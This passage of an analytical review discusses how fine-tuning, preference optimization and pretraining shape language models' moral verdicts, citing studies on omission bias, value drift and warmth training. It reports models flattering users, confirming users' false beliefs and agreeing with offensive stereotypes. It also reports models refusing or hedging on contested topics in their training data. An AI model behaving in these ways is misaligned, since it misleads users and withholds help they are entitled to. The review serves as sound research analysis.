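Lee and colleagues also told the models to answer "yes" or "no" and not to refuse, abstain or hedge. For a model that tends to avoid such decisions, "no" is the closest available answer to abstaining. Some of the omission bias could therefore be reluctance to answer, which the format records as a choice. Offering "I would rather not decide" as a third option would show how much of the bias comes from this reluctance.

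The two frames don't always contain the same information, either. Lee and colleagues introduce the idea with a patient who either is or isn't scheduled for surgery, and treat the medical facts as identical. But a scheduled operation is some evidence that a doctor thought it worthwhile. Likewise, a friend who knows about deer and has prepared to euthanize this one has presumably judged that it won't recover. The researchers excluded cases in which a superior was about to act, because a model might defer to authority, but they didn't rule out deference to someone's judgment. A model that gives weight to that judgment could reasonably say "no" in both frames.

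### Whether caution explains the answers

A defender of the models could say that leaving things alone is sensible when it is unclear what would be best. A chatbot has little information about the user's situation and can't check what the user tells it, so its developer might want it to recommend intervening only when the case for it is strong. Philosophers who think that causing harm is worse than allowing it could favor a similar policy.

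Such a policy can be a coherent view about intervening, even though it isn't a consistent view about what should happen to the deer. Let $v$ be how much better it would be for the deer to die than to go on suffering, and let $c \geq 0$ be a fixed threshold that the improvement must exceed to justify intervening. The model then asks the friend to euthanize the deer only if $v > c$, and stops the friend only if $-v > c$. It answers "no" in both frames whenever $v$ lies between $-c$ and $c$, because the outcomes are then too close to justify intervening.

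Some of the results fit a cautious policy, which should have the most effect where the right outcome is unclear. Omission bias was more common on the contested pairs than on the rest, and it rose as the five roles disagreed more. But a bias towards the word "no" would produce the same pattern, since it too has the most effect when the model has little preference between the outcomes.

The "yes" answers help to tell them apart. Under the policy, a model can never say "yes" in both frames, because $v$ and $-v$ can't both be greater than $c$. When Gemma 3 12B answered directly, it said "yes" in both frames in only 1 percent of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in less than 1 percent, so both could be following something like this policy. Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly wasn't, since it said "yes" in both frames in 23 percent of pairs.

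Reasoning could legitimately reduce the number of double "no" answers if it helped the model decide which outcome was better, but the model should then give consistent answers instead. Across the eight models, reasoning changed 270 of the 517 double "no" pairs into consistent ones and left 174 as they were. It turned the other 73 into double "yes" answers, which a considered policy of caution shouldn't produce even when the model reasons for longer. After reasoning, Gemma 3 12B, the model with the most omission bias, had more than twice as many double "yes" pairs as double "no" pairs.

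Omission bias also depended on how the models reasoned. When Lee and colleagues had the models state a moral principle before answering, the bias averaged 21 percent, down from 30. When the models gave a tentative answer and then imagined the situation with the default reversed, it rose to 57 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 96. A developer's policy would be of little use if changing the prompt could alter its effects so much.

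The differences between model sizes are also a problem for the defence. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and 70B together and presumably wanted the same degree of caution from both, but the 8B model had more than four times as much omission bias. The simpler explanation is that the 8B model was worse at connecting its answer to the outcome, though the 70B model might instead be following the policy more selectively. Lee and colleagues warn that differences in training could also contribute, and they did not test how preference optimization affects the bias.

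Caution can also mean avoiding irreversible mistakes, which these answers often fail to do. Death is irreversible, while a friend who has stopped can still go ahead a minute later. A model that is cautious in this sense would therefore answer "yes" to stopping the friend in the omission frame, because answering "no" allows the irreversible outcome. So a preference for inaction is a poor substitute for caution about consequences, even if both lead to the same answer when the dangerous option requires someone to act.

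None of these choices shows whether a model judges an act impermissible. Someone can say "no" twice because they think euthanizing the deer and leaving it alone are both permissible, or because they think it would be wrong to intervene either way. To learn whether caution has affected a model's moral judgments, researchers would have to ask it separately whether it is permissible to have the friend euthanize the deer, to leave the deer alone, to stop the friend, and to let the friend go ahead. If training for caution makes the model call more of these acts wrong, raters' taste has affected its judgments of permissibility. If the model still calls them permissible but chooses to intervene less often, only its advice has changed.

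## Where differences between base and chat models come from

Cheung and colleagues found biases in the chat version of Llama 3.1 that its base model lacked, but comparing two finished models can't show what produced the difference. Suppose a base model advises reporting the friend's theft in 60 answers out of 100 and the chat version does so in 85. At least five things could explain the increase:

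- The example answers in supervised fine-tuning mostly recommended honesty.
- Raters think people should report theft, so they chose answers that said so.
- Raters like direct answers, and direct answers advise reporting more often.
- The developer told writers and raters that the model should refer crimes to the authorities.
- The base model often rambled or continued the user's message instead of answering. The chat model has the same leaning but states it more reliably.

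Only the third explanation is a surface bias. Telling it apart from the other four is an *attribution problem*, which researchers have often had too little information to solve. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with Americans who had answered opinion polls. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closest to liberal, educated and wealthier people. The models trained on feedback could have absorbed their raters' opinions, since these groups resembled the crowdworkers OpenAI had described. But the difference could also have come from the example answers those models had learned from, or from the instructions OpenAI gave its raters.

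The mathematics of preference training makes the inference even more tempting. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out that, under mild conditions, one can treat any model $\pi_2$ as the result of optimizing any other model $\pi_1$ for some reward. In the notation used here, that reward is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

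where $c(x)$ is any number that depends only on the prompt. The researchers calculated a version of this reward for turning Google's Gemma 2 into Meta's Llama 3.2, weighted to ignore words that neither model would say. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. Nobody had trained Gemma into Llama, and no rater had compared freedom with love. A shift between a base model and a chat model will likewise always look as if somebody had rewarded it. To find the cause, researchers have to follow the model through training or change one ingredient at a time.

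### Stances learned from example answers

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen3, through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. Its test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions are adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for the PRISM dataset.

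At regular points in training, the model wrote five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, where "neutral" includes avoiding the question. Averaging over all the answers on a topic $T$ gives the model's stance $v(T)$, three numbers that add up to one. The *drift* in stance $s$ between two points in training, $t$ and $t'$, is

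$$M_s = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

For instance, if support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 92 percent of them.

The stances changed quickly during fine-tuning, in a direction that depended on the example answers. Bhatia and colleagues compared training on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between users and OpenAI's chatbots, with training on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers written by an earlier OpenAI model. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points, and that share had nearly peaked after 9 percent of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised its share of neutral answers by only 1 point and its share of supportive answers by 15.

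These changes resembled the examples. On the test topics, 72 percent of the sampled WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither collection was meant to teach opinions. According to Bhatia and colleagues, a 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, has since reported the same pattern for safety more broadly.

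Example answers can move a model's stance a long way before anybody rates the model's own answers, but raters may still be the original source. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral conversations and found that 62 percent were refusals rather than balanced discussions. They trace the refusals to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings. OpenAI also had its own policy on controversial subjects. A Llama model that imitates GPT-3.5's answers can acquire the effects of both the ratings and the policy, although Meta's raters never saw those answers. Attributing the whole change to SFT identifies the stage at which this model acquired the stance, but doesn't explain why the example answers contained it.

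### What ordinary preference data changed

The researchers then continued training on UltraFeedback, a set of answers scored by an AI judge, and separately on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. SimPO compares the average log probability per token of the chosen and rejected answers and trains the model until the chosen answer's average is higher by a set margin.

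Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization on these datasets causes "minimal to no value drift". They attribute this to a small value gap, meaning that in most pairs the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. If that is right, raters' values could have had little effect through this data, because raters could seldom choose between different stances.

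The drifts they report for UltraFeedback are not all minimal, however. The table gives them in percentage points.

| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +5 | −5 | +1 |
| Abortion | DPO | +7 | −13 | +6 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +11 | −10 | 0 |
| Immigration | PPO | +11 | −10 | 0 |
| Immigration | DPO | +2 | −12 | +10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +18 | −17 | −1 |
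| Climate action | PPO | +20 | −18 | −1 |
| Climate action | DPO | +1 | −10 | +10 |
| Climate action | SimPO | +27 | −24 | −3 |

Support for climate action rose by 27 points with SimPO, compared with a 15-point rise in support for immigration from Alpaca's examples. If the preference pairs differed mainly in style, a change this large would be some of the best evidence yet that rewarding style can affect stance. Neutral answers became less common in all nine rows, and whether the rise shows a changed verdict depends on what happened to them.

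The model might simply have stopped avoiding the questions. If it had learned from WildChat to refuse, and UltraFeedback rewarded answers that did what the user asked, training would have undone some of that refusal. The DPO result on abortion fits this explanation, since neutral answers fell by 13 points and the two sides gained almost equally.

Climate action is harder to explain this way. Suppose the model began with 45 percent support, 50 percent neutral and 5 percent opposition, which is compatible with drifts the paper reports elsewhere for what appears to be the same model. If the neutral share then fell by 24 points and the ratio of support to opposition stayed the same, the model would end at about 67 percent support and 7 percent opposition. With SimPO's drifts, it would instead end at 72 percent support and 2 percent opposition. Most of the increase in support could therefore come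 from reduced hedging, and a smaller part from a change in the ratio.

DPO's smaller drifts are better evidence of a change in the balance between support and opposition. From the same starting point, support would barely move, at 46 percent, while opposition would rise from 5 to 15 percent. Opposition would then make up about a quarter of the answers that took a side, up from a tenth. Some neutral answers may have concealed support and others opposition, with each method happening to bring out a different group. Even so, if the same preference data push a model towards climate action under one method and away from it under another, the drift can't simply reflect what the judge valued.

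Some of the measured support may also come from how answers were labeled. A person who asks what can be done to fight climate change usually wants suggestions, and an answer that lists them counts as supporting climate action. In the paper's examples, the supportive answer is a list of "effective strategies". If UltraFeedback taught the model to give fuller practical advice, its measured support would rise even if it were no more likely than before to say that governments should act. The 256-token limit on answers could have a similar effect, because an answer that discusses both sides first might be cut off while it still looked neutral, whereas one that starts with its conclusion would not.

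The measure of the value gap also has a weakness. Bhatia and colleagues calculated the distance between the stances of the two answers in each pair, and a distance has no direction. Training depends on the average signed difference and its correlation with style. If 5 percent of the pairs differed strongly and the supportive answer always won, most distances would still be close to zero, but the average signed difference would favour support. The small distances make it unlikely that raters' values had a large effect, but they do not rule out a modest one.

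### When the chosen answer takes a side

To test whether the small value gap explained the small drifts, the researchers built preference data with a large gap. They took 9,453 prompts from the two existing datasets and had a Qwen model answer each one twice, once in favour of a given position and once against it. They marked the supportive answer as chosen in one version of the data and the opposing answer as chosen in the other. The table shows how far the smaller Llama model, already fine-tuned on WildChat, moved in the intended direction.

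| Topic and chosen side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Climate action, support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |
| Death penalty, support | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +14 | +81 | −1 |

The DPO results show that preference optimization can change a model's stance as well as how often the model expresses one. When the preferred answers opposed climate action, the model's support for it fell by 40 points and its opposition rose by 57. Raters with strong moral views could presumably have a similar effect if they regularly saw pairs of conflicting answers.

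The differences between the methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues think PPO's penalty holds the model near its starting point, and SimPO stops making large changes once the chosen answer leads by the required margin. But DPO comes from the same objective as PPO and contains the same penalty in another form. The researchers also trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times as high as they used for PPO and SimPO. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, so DPO may have moved the model further partly because it took larger steps.

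Another of their results suggests that DPO had not reached its theoretical optimum. In theory, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, but in their DPO experiments it allowed more drift. This can happen when training stops early, because β also scales each DPO update.

PPO did not always preserve the stances from fine-tuning either. Starting from the Llama model trained on Alpaca, PPO on the opposing answers raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points and lowered support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 53. The paper reports identical changes for a Qwen model, so one set is presumably a copying error. If the figures are right for Llama, the effect of the same preference data depends heavily on the examples used for fine-tuning.

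The value-gap explanation also has a problem. SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points on UltraFeedback, but by only 24 on the synthetic pairs designed to teach support. PPO raised it by 20 points on UltraFeedback and by 5 on the synthetic pairs. On immigration, UltraFeedback again produced the larger shift with both methods. This comparison assumes that both sets of figures come from the same starting model, as the paper implies, and UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs. Even so, a drift of this size clearly did not require a large difference in stance. Style, helpfulness or a small but consistent preference for one side might have produced it.

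### What the base model brings with it

Chat training might also reveal a tendency that the base model already had. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this by swapping the example answers used to train two models, which they call *cross-tuning*. They finetuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on Tulu-2, a collection of dialogues, and on Flan, a collection of language tasks. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which made 12 models.

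The researchers then measured 32 cognitive biases, each by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, one version asked what share of a company's testing equipment to allocate to a new testing procedure, and the other first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74 percent. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1, and a model's 32 scores formed its bias profile.

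Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining had more similar profiles than models fine-tuned on the same examples. The average distance between profiles was 1.18 within a pretraining group and 1.33 between groups. Grouping the models by fine-tuning examples instead gave distances of 1.24 and 1.28. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. The groups overlapped considerably, though, and OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the first comparison can't isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

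This seems to conflict with the contrast Cheung and colleagues found between base and chat models, but Itzhak and colleagues also report base models with scores near zero. On one test of *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and T5 scored −0.03. The developers' own fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50, respectively. In the cross-tuning experiment, all six OLMo models had negative scores on this test and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever examples they were fine-tuned on.

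Both studies can therefore be right, because fine-tuning may make a bias visible while pretraining influences which bias appears and in which direction. Cheung and colleagues compared models that shared the same pretraining, so they couldn't see its influence. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned every model in their main comparison, so this comparison couldn't show what happens without it.

It is unclear whether this account fits the chat model's preference for inaction. Omission bias was not among the 32 biases. The closest was *status quo bias*, a preference for leaving things as they are, and it followed no clear pattern. Three OLMo models trained on the same dialogues, differing only in random seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27. To learn how much Llama's pretraining contributed to its preference for inaction, researchers would have to put a different base model through the same chat training.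 They would also need several runs of each model, since a single pair could differ by chance.

Pretraining can also affect the reward itself. Christian and colleagues found that a reward model keeps some of the leanings of the language model it started from. They tested ten public reward models, built on either Llama or Gemma, by scoring every possible one-word answer to 54 versions of questions about the best or worst thing ever. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about love and relationships lower. The underlying language models differed in the same way before any chat training.

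To rule out differences in the ratings, the researchers trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. They became close only with about 100,000 preference pairs or more, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. The same ratings can therefore produce reward models with different values, depending on which model is trained on them.

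A reward model's initial leaning may matter on questions that ordinary preference data barely cover. If few pairs set loyalty against fairness, for example, training is unlikely to correct that leaning. On positive questions, Gemma's reward models also ranked words about loyalty higher, while Llama's ranked words about fairness higher. These two values conflict when someone must decide whether to report a friend who stole from a charity. But a high score for the word "loyalty" does not show that a reward model would favor advice to keep quiet, and the study did not test such advice.

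The documents used in pretraining already favour some stances over others. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the stances in training documents with the stances of the models trained on them. They covered eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For OLMo 3, they could do this at several stages:

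| Stage of OLMo 3 | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation between data and model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, main part | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Pretraining, final part | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| DPO | 4.5 | 0.93 |

Both pretraining rows use the same base model, which had already learned from both parts. OLMo 3 leaned the same way on each issue at every stage, and only the strength of its stances changed. So raters probably didn't give the model its political leanings, though they might have strengthened them.

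The correlations can't show how much each stage contributed. They are based on eight issues, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. The datasets also resemble one another, so a model would probably correlate well with a dataset it wasn't trained on. A correlation doesn't measure overall strength, so it would stay the same if every stance became twice as strong. For DPO, the difference between chosen and rejected answers matters more than the overall stance of the documents. Ceron and colleagues describe the relationship as an association rather than proof of a cause.

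Some associations survive preference training almost unchanged. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English. They measured which personality traits and jobs the model associated with each speaker. DPO and two other preference methods barely altered the overall pattern, although they had more effect on associations with explicit racial labels. Fine-tuning the model on examples first reduced the average shift in trait scores after DPO from 0.175 to 0.053. The study did not test moral verdicts, but it is another case in which preference training changed a model's associations with an explicit label more than its associations with a less obvious cue.

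### Moral judgments before and after training

Few of these studies asked models whether an act was wrong. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) did so at each stage of training for three Pythia models and an early Llama model, all with at most 7 billion parameters. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained the models on Anthropic's preference data, first by imitating the chosen answers and then with PPO or DPO. They gave the models 983 short descriptions of acts that people had labelled as morally wrong and asked whether each act was against human morality.

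On average, the models failed to condemn the act in 56.8 percent of cases before any of this training, 38.3 percent after PPO, and 40.3 percent after DPO. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers produced some of the improvement, and preference optimization added more. From these figures alone, ratings appear to have improved many moral verdicts.

But every act in the test was wrong, so "yes" was always the correct answer. A model that ignored the descriptions and simply became more likely to say "yes" would improve its score just as much. There is some reason to suspect this, because the same models' rate of agreement with offensive stereotypes also rose, from under 40 percent to over 80 percent, mostly during fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that training made the models more inclined to agree with users. A general tendency to say "yes" would explain that result and could account for part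 of the apparent moral improvement.

Adding harmless acts to the test would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model at first condemns 43 percent of the wrong acts and 20 percent of the harmless ones. If it later condemns 62 percent of the wrong acts and still 20 percent of the harmless ones, it has become better at telling them apart. If the rate for harmless acts has also risen, to 39 percent, the model has become more likely to condemn both kinds of act by the same amount. Reversing the question, as in Huang's flip pairs, would then show whether the model had become stricter or just more likely to answer "yes".

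### Separating raters' values from their surface biases

Even if preference optimization does change a model's moral verdicts, the cause could be raters' moral views or their taste in style. Both influence the model through the raters' choices between responses, so knowing that the change occurred at this stage doesn't show which one caused it. To separate them, researchers would have to vary each while holding the other constant.

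Researchers could start by changing the raters. They would give two groups with different moral views, perhaps about how much people owe their friends, the same instructions and the same pairs of answers to rate. The answers in each pair would give different verdicts but match in length, tone and format, so style could not decide any of the choices. The researchers would then train two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one on each group's choices. If the copies' verdicts differed by more than changing the random seed produces, the extra difference would come from the groups' judgments of content.

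The next step would be to have one group of raters also choose between the original answers, before their style was matched, and to train a third copy of the model on those choices. If its verdicts differed from those of the copy trained on the same group's choices between matched answers, the differences in style would be responsible.

Researchers need to collect new ratings for the matched answers rather than reuse the labels from the original texts. Suppose a rater originally chose "keep quiet" over "report it" only because the first answer was kinder. If a researcher made both answers equally kind but kept the label, the pair would train the model to prefer silence for its own sake, turning a surface bias into a moral preference.

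Everything else should stay the same, including the base model, the example answers, the training method and the number of pairs. The results from Alpaca and WildChat suggest repeating the comparison starting from more than one fine-tuned model, and the results on reward models suggest using more than one base model. Refusals and neutral answers would again need to be counted separately.

Suppose the models trained on the two groups' ratings of style-matched answers both advise reporting the theft about 80 percent of the time. If a model trained on the first group's ratings of the original answers does so only 60 percent of the time, the raters' taste in style has changed the advice, and the difference in their moral views has not. If the two groups' models instead differ by 20 points whether or not the answers are matched for style, the change comes from the raters' moral views rather than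 their taste in style.

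## Experiments that train a surface preference into a model

Instead of training models on different groups of raters, which takes a lot of work, several researchers have trained a style or a taste into a model directly and then tested the model on other questions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* and found that the warmer models got more facts wrong.

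### Warmth training

The researchers started with 3,667 answers from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each answer in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts unchanged. GPT-4o had to write as the user's closest friend would, with empathy, reassurance, an inclusive "we" and validation of the user's feelings, but without emoji or much extra length. These instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

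The researchers then fine-tuned five chat models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o) to imitate the rewritten answers. This was supervised fine-tuning, so it involved no raters or reward. They measured warmth by comparing the probability that GPT-2, an older model, assigned to an answer after words like "My friend said" with the probability it assigned after words like "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each model after two passes with its original version. People also rated the new answers as warmer.

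The warm models made more errors on all four tests:

| Test | What it asks | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam cases, reworded as questions about a relative | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, and warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 points on average. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than this average, so it presumably describes particular models or conditions. In one example, when asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral Small apologized for an earlier mix-up, told the user they were absolutely right, and named John Swinney. The correct answer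 is Alex Salmond.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added wrong beliefs to the questions, as when a user asks for the capital of France and says they think it is London. All the models then made more errors, and the gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points, or 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. When the user expressed sadness without stating a belief, the gap widened to 11.9 points.

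About 7 of the 11 points appear even when the user states no belief, so only about 4 come from greater agreement with the user. Warmth training therefore seems to have changed the models' default answers as well as their answers to users who state a belief. But some questions hint at what the user suspects. Someone who asks whether vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat may well be worried that they do, and the warm Llama 70B replied that many sometimes can. The trivia questions contain few such hints, so the 4.9-point rise on that test is probably the clearest evidence that the default answers changed.

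### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, but the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters rather than 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

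The most useful control was a set of cold versions of three of the models, which Ibrahim and colleagues trained on the same conversations but with direct, concise and neutral answers. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold versions also made consistently fewer errors than the warm versions, and this difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of conditions.

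According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If it had lost or distorted facts when it added the warmth, the cold answers should contain the same errors. This is reassuring because the researchers checked only 50 of the warm answers by hand, and even if all 50 were faultless, as many as 6 percent of the others could contain errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold answers may differ from the warm ones in more than warmth. They also had to use a lower learning rate when training GPT-4o on the cold answers, so that training may have had less effect. Warmth is still the most likely cause because the results were consistent across models.

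The evidence is weaker on refusals. On three of the four tests, the researchers left out answers in which a model declined or claimed not to know. If a warm model guessed where the original had claimed not to know, it would therefore appear to make more errors. The warm and original models refused openly harmful requests at similar rates, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training weakens models' safety under adversarial prompts.

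### From wrong facts to moral verdicts

The training examples were meant to differ from ordinary answers only in style, but the models still changed what they said about medicine and history. This is evidence against treating style and content as independent, as in the simple case where a bonus for style left verdicts unchanged.

Ibrahim and colleagues also prompted three of the original models to be warm, without further training. Accuracy often fell, though less than after fine-tuning and less consistently. When the question included a false belief, the drop reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B. This suggests that the models' warm answers were already less accurate than their plain ones before any warmth training. Reweighting could change moral verdicts only if a surface feature such as warmth were similarly correlated with the verdict. However, the prompt asked for reassurance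 and validation as well as a friendly tone, so it may have affected the content directly.

The direction of the effect on moral verdicts is harder to predict. A rise in errors means that answers moved away from the truth, but it doesn't show whether a warm model would favour reporting a friend's theft from a charity. Kindness towards the friend favours silence, while kindness towards the people the charity serves favours reporting. A warm model might also excuse a theft if the user committed it, or condemn the thief more harshly if the user lost money.

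Warmth might also make verdicts less reliable without favoring either side. Suppose training turned 15 percent of a model's answers into coin tosses. A model that had advised reporting the theft 95 times in 100 would now do so about 88 times, while one that had been evenly divided would remain so. A factual test counts both random changes and a consistent shift in one direction as errors. To tell them apart on moral questions, a researcher would need cases where the original model leans each way.

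Ibrahim and colleagues mention early evidence that warm models affirm users more often when users ask for personal advice, including when the models should not. Affirming someone is closer to giving a moral verdict than answering a trivia question is. But it can mean comforting them or telling them that they acted rightly, and the ELEPHANT tests showed that these can change separately.

Warmth training also differs from training on ratings. All of its examples were very warm, whereas raters usually have a moderate preference for warmth. This may not be the main difference, since a weak KL penalty can greatly magnify a moderate preference. But preference optimization would favour warm answers that the model could already write, and these might be less effusive than GPT-4o's imitation of a closest friend and differ in how often they agree with the user.

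### A model rewarded for its own arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model on moral dilemmas and rewarded it for good arguments, hoping that it would also make better moral judgments. They did not intend to give the model a surface bias, but the reward favoured a particular style.

The researchers extracted dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. They used a logic program to select the 156 in which a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The policy, a small Gemma 4 model called 4B, argued each dilemma from five assigned moral theories, including Kantian ethics and utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers to each prompt. The same model acted as the rater and compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order. The researchers recorded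 a tie if changing the order changed the winner.

A variant of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties turned the results into a strength $s_i$ for each answer $y_i$:

$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\, e^{s_j}}, \qquad \nu > 1$$

The constant ν controls how common ties are. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40 percent of the time and tie in the remaining 20 percent. The reward was the strength minus a penalty for length:

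$$r_i = s_i - 0.3 \cdot \frac{|y_i| - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of the answer, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight answers' lengths. Training raised the probability of answers whose reward was above the average reward of the other seven.

The judge preferred longer answers, and the length penalty removed this preference from the reward within each group of eight. Yet the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words during training, another case in which correcting the reward for length bias did not control how much the policy wrote. The penalty compares an answer only with the other seven in its group, so if all eight grow by 300 words, none loses reward. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues consider the growth a side effect of the new style, which tends to need more words.

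### What the reward did to the style

The model's answers sounded more like rulings on its second pass through the dilemmas. It used "must", "should" and similar words more often than on the first pass, by 1.01 standard deviations. It also used "because" and "though" less often and wrote shorter, simpler sentences. For example, an early answer gave reasons why a person has dignity, while a later one stated what "we must" do to resolve the question.

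Longer answers contain more of most words. When adjusted for length, the rise in "must" and "should" was 0.26 standard deviations. Both figures compare the second pass with the first, so they exclude any changes from the first pass.

The reward explains much of the change in style. It favoured words like "must" more than any other feature the researchers measured, and features with more reward tended to increase more (a rank correlation of 0.61). A second model trained on computer-generated dilemmas showed most of the same changes, so the novels were not the main cause. This is fairly direct evidence that an AI judge's stylistic preferences can shape a policy's writing through the reward, even when nobody chose those preferences.

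Words like "must", however, can change the verdict as well as the style. "You could report the theft" means that reporting it is permissible, while "you must report the theft" means that it is required. Some of the change in style may therefore have been a change from calling acts permissible to calling them required. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues find that "can", "may" and "might" also became more common, and conclude that the model had become more prescriptive without becoming dogmatic. But word counts can't show whether the model now judged more acts to be required.

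### What happened to its moral judgments

The researchers compared the trained model with the original on three existing collections of moral questions. They reversed the order of the two options in MoralChoice. From ELEPHANT, they used posts by people seeking advice. In the third test, the models chose the moral of a fable from five answers.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
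| Verdict flips when the options change places, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more direct and about half as likely to change its verdict when the order of the options changed. Its sycophancy barely changed, and its accuracy on fables fell by 3.1 points (95 percent interval 1.5 to 4.8). These results support the conclusion of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues that a developer can train a model to be more consistent without improving its judgment. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may accept whatever premise the user offers because that is the easiest way to reach a verdict.

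None of these measures shows whether the model now favours different acts. A drop in flips could mean that the model holds the same leanings more firmly, as with a smaller $s$ in Huang's formula, or that most of the unstable cases settled on one side. If the 7.7 percent of dilemmas that stopped flipping had all settled on the same side and nothing else had changed, the share of verdicts for that side would have risen by only about 4 points. But other verdicts could have reversed in both orders without affecting the flip rate. The researchers would have needed to report which option the model chose before and after.

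The rate of siding with both parties could also stay the same even if training changed which people the model excused. Training changed the style in much the same way under all five moral theories, but the training prompts assigned the theory, so this result doesn't show which one the model would follow if left to choose.

The scores for hedging and framing depend on which model does the scoring. In the table, each model scored its own answers to the advice questions, and the original model's score for accepting the user's framing was 5.2 percent. When a larger Gemma model with 31 billion parameters scored the same answers, the figure was 54.3 percent. The larger model's scores also rose after training, by 4.3 points. This is some evidence that the increase is real, but neither percentage is a good estimate of how often the original model accepts the user's framing.

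No person rated the trained model's arguments, but the researchers did test the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and other people had scored. The judge saw each pair in both orders and failed to choose the same winner in about a third of pairs. When it did choose the same winner, it agreed with the human scores 78.5 percent of the time. Training made the model's own verdicts steadier, but as a judge it then chose inconsistently in nearly half of pairs.

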